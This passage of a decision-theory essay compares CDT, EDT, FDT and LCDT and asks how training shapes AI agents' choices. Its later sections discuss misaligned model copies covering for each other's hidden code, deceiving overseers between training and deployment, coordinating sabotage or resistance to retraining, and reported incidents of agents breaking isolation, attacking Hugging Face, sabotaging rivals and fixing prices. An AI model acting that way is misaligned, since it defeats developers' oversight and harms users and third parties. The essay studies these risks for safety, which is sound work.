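Greene thinks the two sides are imagining different experiments. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the bank balance fixed, accepting always leaves people $1,000 richer. If she varies the decision theory that people use, and lets the psychologist examine them, the people whose theory tells them to refuse end up richer. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks a person can favour one-boxing without giving up the causal motivation behind CDT. The training methods described earlier differ in the same way, since policy-gradient methods vary the act and evolution strategies vary the whole policy. This explains why they can train agents towards opposite choices in the same problem, but it doesn't tell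 us which experiment defines rational choice.

The argument from riches doesn't clearly support EDT either. Evidential decision theorists also tend to end up poor when both boxes are transparent, and Greene points out that someone with another theory could then ask both them and causal decision theorists why they aren't rich.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends two-boxing when the predictor relies on statistical patterns in how different categories of people choose. Such a predictor would be far from perfect but accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Neal hopes it will be clear to everyone that a person facing this predictor should take both boxes. Near-perfect prediction, by contrast, would require simulating the person's thoughts, he argues. If an accurate simulation is itself conscious, someone deciding between the boxes can't tell whether she is the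 original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the prediction, so CDT recommends one-boxing.

For example, suppose a chooser thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, and cares about the money either way. By taking one box, it gains an average of $500,000 from the prediction and gives up an average of $500. Neal considers simulating a human participant beyond present technology, but simulating a language model only requires running it on the same prompt. If the two runs sample their answers independently and training rewards only the answer of the run that faces the boxes, training will still favour two-boxing. So on Neal's reading of CDT, ordinary training could produce agents that two-box where CDT recommends one-boxing, at least if the model is unsure which run it is.

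### Extracting money from an agent that follows CDT

Lewis's reply works because the two-boxer never had a chance at the million. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) therefore looked for a problem in which the agent could decline to take part and lose nothing, but CDT tells it to pay.

In the Adversarial Offer, two boxes cost $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so any box he buys has a 25% chance of containing money. He would be paying $1 for a box worth $0.75 on average, so EDT recommends buying nothing.

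CDT uses the probabilities the buyer assigns before taking his own choice into account. At most one box is empty, so the two boxes' probabilities of containing money add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more. That box appears to be worth at least $1.50, so CDT recommends buying it for an expected profit of at least $0.50. Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

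Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn this into a certain loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so CDT recommends paying the $0.20, even though he could keep all his money by refusing both offers.

*Dutch-Booking CDT* describes a related scheme that uses side bets. Suppose an agent facing a 90% accurate predictor thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. While taking both boxes, it would pay $0.45 for a ticket worth $1 if the opaque box is full. Afterwards it would put the chance of a full box at 10% and sell the ticket for $0.15, losing $0.30 whatever is in the box. The scheme depends on a gap between the agent's causal and evidential expectations, so it doesn't work on an agent that already knows it will take both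 boxes and expects the opaque one to be empty.

The seller needs to predict the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance. This weakens one of several replies available to defenders of CDT, that nobody can predict them well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in each box she predicts he won't take. At least one box will then look worth $1.05 or more to him, but the box he takes will contain about $0.95 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against people. A seller with the source code of a deterministic program could predict it perfectly.

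The buyer could toss a coin to decide which box to take. If the seller can't predict how it will land, the buyer profits on average. But the seller may be able to see him toss it, and could then empty both boxes.

Another reply accepts the Monday payment as a harmless inconsistency over time, like the one in Newcomb's problem, where CDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing before the prediction but two-boxing afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in Newcomb's problem the prediction comes between the two decisions and ends the agent's influence over the box's contents. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

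Others might modify CDT. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help if the buyer can't randomise, because none of his three options is ratifiable. Choosing a whole policy on Monday avoids the certain loss but not the average loss in the single offer. A more promising change would let the buyer consider several probability distributions and judge each option by its expected value under the least favourable one. He would then decline both boxes, while still two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can therefore avoid the trap, but only by giving up the usual assumption that an agent has one probability for each event.

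Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends a version of CDT, denies that the theory should recommend buying a box. He argues in *More troublesome sequential choices* that an option must have the highest expected value at the moment of choice, when the buyer's beliefs already reflect what he is about to do. Neither box passes this test, and neither does declining, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he makes a profit on average and does better than a follower of EDT. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that declining is intuitively better than buying, but he also finds it understandable to say that rationality gives no verdict. Schwarz's version of CDT avoids recommending the loss, but it gives little guidance to a buyer facing a very good predictor.

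An agent trained on these offers probably wouldn't lose money in the long run. If the seller predicts the agent's sampled action with 75% accuracy, buying loses $0.25 on average and declining earns nothing, so the agent learns to decline. If she knows only the agent's action probabilities and predicts by sampling from them, the one ratifiable policy is to buy each box half the time. This policy earns $0.50 per round, although the agent may not settle on it, depending on how it explores. The agent most at risk is one that learned causal reasoning on other tasks and then meets such an offer for the first time.

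### Cases against EDT

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is a sign of cancer but not a cause. Suppose smoking is worth 1 to the agent, cancer is worth −100, and 20% of smokers get cancer compared with 2% of abstainers. Under standard EDT, the expected value of smoking is 17 points lower than that of abstaining, so a population that followed EDT would give up the benefit of smoking without lowering its cancer rate. The tickle defence helps only an agent that can detect its own craving.

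Reward-driven training handles this case well. An agent that sometimes smokes at random will find that cancer is no more common after smoking than after abstaining, because its random choices are independent of the lesion. The same independence that pushes training towards two-boxing also keeps the agent from being misled by correlations.

XOR blackmail is more damaging to EDT because someone else profits from its advice, as the seller in the Adversarial Offer profits from CDT's. An agent that follows EDT would pay on getting the letter, so the blackmailer sends it whenever there is no scandal. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, the blackmailer collects $100 million from the agent 99% of the time.

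Training can produce this mistake too. If the blackmailer foresees the action that the model will actually draw, agents that receive a letter lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing. A value learner that chooses after the letter arrives will therefore learn to pay, as EDT recommends. Averaged over all episodes, including those without a letter, paying costs $99 million more than refusing, so the designer would have been better off with CDT.

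Arif Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" problem causes trouble for both theories. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing, and the other box is empty. After choosing, the agent has to bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. These are the total payoffs of two plans:

| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
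|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take both boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

With an 80% accurate predictor, EDT recommends the plan in the first row, although the other plan pays $50 more whatever the prediction. An evidential decision theorist can answer that the first plan earns $85 on average and the other $15. CDT can also lead to a plan that does $50 worse than an alternative, if the agent takes into account how it will bet later. According to Neal, Ahmed wanted to show that the complaint "you could have done better" applies to both theories. Neal doubts that anyone could set up this problem without simulating the agent's thoughts.

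### Objections to FDT

FDT has the apparent advantage of recommending one-boxing, smoking, and refusing to pay in XOR blackmail. But Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, thinks its advice is sometimes insane. Suppose you can prevent a blackmailer from ruining you by paying $1, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz replies that you have already received the threat, so you can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

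In his Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and agents who follow it lead much worse lives than agents who follow CDT.

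Another objection is that FDT is incomplete. An agent using it must consider what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't in fact give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false mathematical statement, so the agent can't reach a useful answer without further rules. Yudkowsky and Soares leave finding those rules as an open problem. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice. That supposition wouldn't contradict mathematics, and in a trained model it would correspond to a supposition about the weights, which a developer can vary.

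Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT's followers do better. They may receive fewer threats, but once a threat has arrived, someone who follows CDT does better. A hostile predictor could also single out FDT's followers for bad options. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that any theory can lose to another in a problem that rewards people for using the other one, so they looked for voluntary losses. Orthodox CDT does badly by that test in the Adversarial Offer, but given the objections to the alternatives, the premise that CDT is incorrect is far from established.

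### What a designer would want on reflection

A designer doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree, because the right theory for her AI may differ from the correct theory of rational choice. Schwarz grants that an engineer who wants an agent to earn as much as possible over its lifetime should consider how the agent's dispositions affect the situations it will meet. He allows that FDT might be the best choice for purely selfish agents in a world like ours, but he doesn't think this would make FDT's advice rational.

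A designer who accepts CDT can reach a similar conclusion, because building an agent that one-boxes causes a later predictor to fill the box. If predictors will examine her AI after she builds it, she should regard a two-boxing AI as badly built, even though she thinks two-boxing is rational. This reasoning doesn't apply to predictions made before she built the AI. A comment quoted in *Can you control the past* points out that son-of-CDT has the same limit.

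A designer could also change what the agent cares about without changing its decision theory. Schwarz says he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose a prisoner cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own. If her twin stays silent, staying silent means two years in total and confessing means ten. If her twin confesses, the total is ten either way. CDT therefore gives her a reason to stay silent and no reason to confess.

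Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks it practically never arises in worlds like ours. This is less reassuring for software, since people may be able to run it in advance to see what it will do.

The designer may not always want cooperation. In the market-stall game, two copies that hold their prices earn more for both vendors, but their customers pay more. A designer who cares about the customers might prefer the copies to undercut each other, even though this lowers the average reward. Similarly, the assertive fleet of cars scores best for its maker but leaves other drivers worse off. So an agent can fail the standard of average reward and still be the one its designer would want on reflection, or the reverse. Some designers might also choose causal agents for safety, if they expect such agents to coordinate less with their copies.

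One participant in the discussion of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* suggested teaching a model to think from its developer's perspective and look for the policy the developer would want all its copies to follow. This would build the developer's wishes into the decision procedure more directly than choosing among CDT, EDT and FDT, but it relies on the model accurately understanding what the developer wants.

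### Does falling reward show a broken algorithm?

Average reward fell during the Kimi training because the updates did not account for how the copies' behaviour would change, and readers disagreed about whether this was a failure. One reader compared the result to learning to pull the worse of two levers. The better lever gives a reward of 1 or 2 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. The other gives 1 six times out of seven and 3 otherwise, for an average of about 1.29. The reader argued that an algorithm that reliably taught a model to pull the second lever would be catastrophically broken, even if a theory had predicted that result.

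Another participant rejected the comparison because copies of the policy influence the reward in the Kimi training, whereas the payoffs of the levers don't depend on the policy. Ordinary training would therefore find the better lever. But in the twin dilemma, the theory of Bell and colleagues predicts defection, and a correctly written program will produce it.

The discussion also included an analogy with chess, where a program's win rate against itself can fall as it improves if better players draw more often. The critic objected that chess is zero-sum, so the average result can't change. A reply suggested counting a win as +10 and a loss as −1. If a draw still counted as 0, the players would average 4.5 points each in a decisive game and nothing in a draw, so average reward would fall as the program improved and drew more often. This shows that falling self-play reward doesn't always indicate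 a worse agent. It is a less convincing defence of the Kimi result, though, because a developer whose copies are playing the twin dilemma may well want them to score more points, whereas a chess developer wants strong play and has no use for decisive games as such.

The critic judges the Kimi training by average reward, and by that standard it clearly failed. The participant who defended the algorithm was partly making a factual claim about what it does, which doesn't depend on any standard. But the participant also called the choice of algorithm a "tool for the job" issue. On this view, ordinary reinforcement learning suits a developer who wants agents that settle where CDT would, and it is good enough for purposes such as making AI good at mathematics. That is a judgement about what the developer would want on reflection. Neither side relied on a claim about the true norm of rational choice.

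The two positions are mostly compatible, because the program can work exactly as the theory predicts and still be the wrong choice for a developer who wanted the copies to earn more. The defender also said that nobody had formalised the theory for a kind of reinforcement learning that avoids this result. That claim is too strong, because the performative methods described earlier restore the missing term, though so far only for problems with few states and actions.

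## What it would mean for safety and for predicting AI behaviour

A developer can usually predict more about a model's behaviour from its goals than from its decision theory, since different decision theories recommend the same actions on most tasks. The theory matters when the outcome depends on agents whose choices are correlated with the model's, or on someone who has predicted what the model will do.

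Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to review code that another copy wrote. If the model is honest, its decision theory should make little difference to the review. But if each copy has its own hidden aim, whether they cover for each other depends partly on whether each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's choice.

A company might give a model access to sensitive systems only if it predicts from tests that the model won't misuse them. If a misaligned model gets access anyway and would gain from misusing it, CDT and EDT both recommend misuse. An updateless model might hold back, because its policy of holding back is why it passed the tests.

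One participant in the discussion of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* suggested that current AI systems may be safer or more predictable if they settle on the choices CDT would make than if they follow FDT or an updateless theory. The claim about predictability is strongest when one option is better whatever the other agent does, because an observer can then predict a causal agent from its payoffs alone. To predict an agent that follows EDT, the observer also needs to know how closely the agent thinks the other's choice matches its own, and that estimate could change when the agent reads its own logs. When neither option is better in every case, a causal agent's choice also depends on what it expects the other agent to do.

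### Why causal agents might be safer

Two copies of a misaligned model work in separate sandboxes and can't communicate. Each hides a project of its own in its code and reviews the other's code. If one copy approves the other's hidden project, the other gains 2 points and the reviewer loses 1, because a human may later find the project and blame the reviewer.

| Your points | Other copy approves | Other copy reports |
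|---|---|---|
| You approve | +1 | −1 |
| You report | +2 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Copies that follow causal decision theory will therefore report each other, while copies that follow evidential decision theory will approve if they think their choices are likely enough to match.

The Kimi note makes a similar point about schemers, which are models that hide their aims to pursue them later. Schemers that behave as CDT recommends might find some takeover strategies harder. One commenter went further and called the push towards CDT one of the few features of reinforcement learning that make us safer by default.

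People were already worrying in 2022 about models that don't follow causal decision theory. After an evaluation in which language models gave one-boxing answers, a forum commenter argued that training on human feedback had backfired. Another replied that one-boxing was good news, but the first was worried about myopic models, which optimize only for the present step. A myopic agent that follows causal decision theory won't give up reward now to benefit later copies of itself, but one that follows EDT or FDT might, because its sacrifice is evidence that earlier copies made the same sacrifice for it. A long series of such copies could then carry out a plan that spans many steps, even though each copy optimizes only for its own step.

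Evan Hubinger and Adam Shimi had already proposed a decision theory meant to rule out deception, "lonely CDT", in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. An agent following it uses a causal model of the world, but when it decides, it cuts the last link in every path from its decision to other agents' decisions and to its own later ones. It therefore chooses as if it could not influence any of those decisions.

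They changed CDT because the ordinary version permits deception. Deceiving an overseer is a way of causing her to do something, and CDT counts everything an action causes. One of their test problems, in its smallest version, has one training step and one deployment step, and the agent can't tell which it is in:

- If it defects in training, it gets 1 point and the overseer stops it.
- If it cooperates in training, it gets nothing and moves on to deployment.
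- In deployment, defecting is worth 4 points and cooperating nothing.

Hubinger and Shimi want the agent to defect every time, so that its developers catch it in training. An agent that always defects earns 1 point, but one that defects five eighths of the time averages about 1.56. A causal agent that expected to always defect would see that it could get 4 points instead of 1 by cooperating in training, so it wouldn't always defect. The LCDT agent assumes that its action can't affect the overseer. It is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting in training, and defecting is better in deployment, so it always defects.

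This protection makes the agent much less useful. An LCDT agent wouldn't ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that asking won't affect what the person does. It also can't follow a plan that depends on influencing its own later decisions. Hubinger and Shimi suggest using such agents mainly to simulate human reasoning, a task that only requires predicting what the person would do. The method also fails if the agent's model represents the overseer as a mechanism in which no single part is an agent, since there is then no link to cut. Ordinary training won't produce LCDT by accident, because it rewards an agent for influencing people and its own later steps whenever this raises its score.

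### How causal agents can still coordinate

The two reviewers report each other only because each cares about its own project. If both want the same project to succeed and give equal weight to a loss by either copy, approving adds 2 points and subtracts 1, so CDT recommends approving. Copies of one model might well share an aim, such as preventing the developer from retraining them.

Copies that follow CDT can also coordinate when a plan needs all of them. Suppose each of two copies gains 4 points if both sabotage a server, and loses 4 if it tries alone. A causal copy takes part if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to. An evidential copy that is certain the two will choose alike takes part whatever it first expected the other to do. Causal copies could therefore both act, or both stay passive because each expects the other to.

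Copies of the same model may find it easy to guess what the others will do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model came online at the same time to build a game. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

Communication makes coordination easier still. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents gathered information for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks, though this doesn't show which decision theory they followed.

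Agents that meet repeatedly may not need private messages to coordinate prices. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents set prices for goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, and told each agent to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. A causal agent has a reason to do this, since undercutting the others today may cause them to undercut it tomorrow.

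The safety argument is therefore strongest for misaligned copies that have separate aims, meet only once and can't communicate. A developer who relies on this argument also has to keep the copies isolated.

### Why causal agents might be worse

With the same payoffs, failing to cooperate can be a drawback when the copies are doing what their developer wants. Suppose each copy can spend an hour documenting its changes, which loses it 1 point on its own task and gains the other copy 2 points. Causal copies that care only about their own tasks won't write the documentation, so each will end up with 0 points instead of the 1 it would get if both did.

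The Kimi note predicts that "multiagent turf wars" are more likely between causal agents, and says they could destabilise a company's internal security. Anthropic staged such a conflict, based on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. Three instances of one model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

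Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes for each model, each lasting up to four hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of them. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The most capable models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict, so they weren't always gentler.

This experiment wasn't a test of decision theory. Anthropic's newer models tend to agree with EDT more often, but they also differ from the older ones in many other ways. Anthropic suspects the results depend partly on how consistently a model considers what the other agents have in mind. Still, we have a reason to expect more sabotage from causal agents. Killing a rival's process helps an agent's task whatever the rival does, but if all three copies do it, none of them finishes. An agent that recognised the others as copies, and expected them to choose as it did,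 would have a reason to hold back even before anyone proposed a truce.

Larger groups of agents can lose more. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They ran programs that checked for a free slot 30 times a second, which flooded the system with requests. In one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each extra request may have helped the agent that sent it, even though the flood hurt them all.

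The reasoning resembles a familiar argument against voting. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the example of a candidate who is losing by 50,220 votes to 50,833, so one more vote would almost certainly change nothing. But suppose 700 of that candidate's supporters stay at home because they all accept this argument. If they had all rejected it and voted, their candidate would have won. Thousands of instances of one model could make the same mistake if each skips a slow safety check because it seems pointless in any single case.

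Some correlated agents may be too far away to influence. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that a large enough universe contains distant agents who reason much as we do. If we help promote their values, that is evidence that they are helping to promote ours. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by helping, would gain 2 points from the distant agents' help, and thinks that its own helping makes theirs 60 percentage points more likely. Under EDT, helping is worth 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2 points more than not helping, so EDT recommends it. CDT recommends against helping, because the agent's choice has no effect on what the distant agents do and so only causes the 1-point loss.

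The Kimi note claims that CDT leaves out mechanisms that may be crucial for avoiding the worst futures and reaching the best ones. It doesn't list them, but a participant in the discussion said that commercial incentives wouldn't lead AI systems to consider ECL. How much would be lost by ignoring these mechanisms is very uncertain. Nobody has measured how strongly distant agents' choices correlate with ours, and someone who accepts CDT would deny that anything is lost.

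Threats are a more ordinary problem, especially for an agent that other people can inspect. Suppose an extortionist can do damage worth 10 points and demands 3 to refrain, and he mostly threatens agents that he expects to pay. Once the threat has arrived, paying saves 7 points, so a CDT agent pays. An agent with a policy of refusing loses 10 whenever someone threatens it by mistake. If it receives m threats for every one that a payer receives, refusing is the better policy as long as m is below 0.3. An EDT agent will usually pay too, because the threat has already arrived, so the difference comes from updatelessness. A causal agent can refuse in order to discourage later threats, but it has no such reason if it expects only one threat.

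Causal agents are also bad at extortion. If the victim refuses and carrying out the threat would leave the agent worse off, CDT recommends not carrying it out. People who know this can ignore a one-off threat from such an agent.

Causal agents have the same difficulty with promises. A developer might offer a misaligned model better treatment now if it reveals a hidden flaw later. Once it has been treated better, a causal agent that would rather keep the flaw hidden has no reason to reveal it, unless it expects further deals. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* likens keeping such a bargain to cooperating with your past self, and argues that this consideration lies outside decision theory. That framing may make the advice to keep bargains easier to accept, but a developer would still need to train the model to follow it.

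### Son-of-CDT

A causal agent may see an advantage in becoming a different kind of agent. If it can rewrite its own decision procedure, under CDT it should choose the successor whose adoption would have the best effects. This successor is called "son-of-CDT".

Suppose the agent can rewrite itself at noon. At three o'clock a predictor will examine it and set up a Newcomb's problem, with 5 points in the transparent box and 10 in the opaque box if the predictor expects the agent to one-box. Becoming a one-boxer at noon would cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, so the agent would earn 10 points instead of 5. CDT therefore recommends the change.

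A second predictor offers the same two boxes, but she examined the agent at nine in the morning. She foresaw the rewrite and what the successor would do, and she has already filled her opaque box or left it empty. Nothing the agent does at noon can affect her decision. A successor that takes both of her boxes gets 5 points more whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent therefore designs its successor to take one box from the afternoon predictor and both from the morning predictor.

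| Predictor examines the agent | Reward if successor one-boxes | Reward if successor two-boxes | Successor that CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the rewrite | 10 | 5 | One-boxes |
| Before the rewrite, box full | 10 | 15 | Two-boxes |
| Before the rewrite, box empty | 0 | 5 | Two-boxes |

The same rule applies to copies. The agent will want copies it makes after noon to cooperate with each other, because the rewrite causes all of them to do so. But a copy that split off in the morning may now be considering its own rewrite. The agent and this copy will probably make the same choice, but neither choice causes the other. Each therefore designs a successor that defects against the other's successor, unless the other copy can inspect the design and respond to it. Neither successor has a reason to take part in ECL, since no rewrite affects the distant agents.

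These exceptions can last indefinitely. The successor will take both of the morning predictor's boxes even if it opens them twenty years later. It won't rewrite itself again to correct this, because by the standard it acquired at noon, one-boxing there would only lose 5 points. So someone who thinks one-boxing is correct shouldn't expect a causal agent to reach the right theory by improving itself. A model that can't change its own weights would still face a similar choice if it helped design or train the next model.

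### Would commercial pressure solve the problem?

One commenter on the Kimi note asked whether AI companies were likely to neglect this problem, given their large commercial incentives to make their AI systems coordinate, at least with each other, and avoid turf wars.

Another participant answered that those incentives are only strong enough to produce son-of-CDT. A company benefits if the copies it deploys next month cooperate, and it can cause them to cooperate by training them now. It gains nothing when a model one-boxes for a predictor who made her prediction before the training, or when a model cooperates with distant civilisations.

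A third considered son-of-CDT an unlikely result, because training against defection would probably move models towards EDT, FDT or updateless decision theory. The reply was that a company could easily teach a model to think from its developer's perspective, and the model would then follow whatever decision theory that perspective implied.

The son-of-CDT argument is about what companies have a reason to pay for, and the reply is about what a model would learn from the training they pay for. Kimi learned some broader sympathy for CDT from a narrow set of games, so a model could also learn more cooperation than its developer needed, though no experiment has tested this. A tester could look for son-of-CDT by varying the date of the prediction, because son-of-CDT would one-box only if the predictor examined the model after the relevant training, whereas the date makes no difference to FDT.

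Commercial pressure may also produce cooperation that nobody else wants, like the agents' price-fixing. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, developers will probably find it hard to achieve cooperation while avoiding both collusion and conflict.

### Comparing the remedies

Team rewards are probably the easiest remedy, but a shared reward doesn't necessarily change a model's decision theory, since causal agents respond to it too. A shared reward also covers only the agents on one team. The three agents in Anthropic's conflict had incompatible orders, and in practice such agents may work for different customers.

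The shared aim can also be dangerous because it gives misaligned causal agents a reason to act together. One commenter predicted that a model trained to coordinate many subagents would learn to be adversarial only towards instances outside the task.

Training a model's views on decision theory directly could change its behaviour in situations that no team reward covers, but only if the model acts on the views it states. The Kimi experiment showed an effect only in the opposite direction, from choices to stated views.

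The developer would also have to decide which views to train. Cooperation among copies is valuable if their goals match the developer's and dangerous if they don't, and she may not know which is the case. The training could also have side effects. Learning to defect barely affected Kimi's capabilities, but a participant in the discussion thought directly training a model to endorse CDT might do more harm.

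For these reasons it seems sensible to measure before intervening. DTBench's developers wanted their questionnaire to help them decide whether to intervene. The Kimi note also recommends measuring in more realistic settings and studying which mitigations work. Waiting is risky if companies deploy many causal agents in the meantime, and a questionnaire might miss the change if it affects only how models act and not how they answer questions.

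Developers could test when copies of an agent cooperate by giving them separate tasks on a shared machine and opening a communication channel between them in only some runs. If the copies cooperate only when the channel is open, developers can limit which of them work together by controlling which ones can communicate. If they also cooperate when it is closed, isolating them won't be enough to prevent cooperation.
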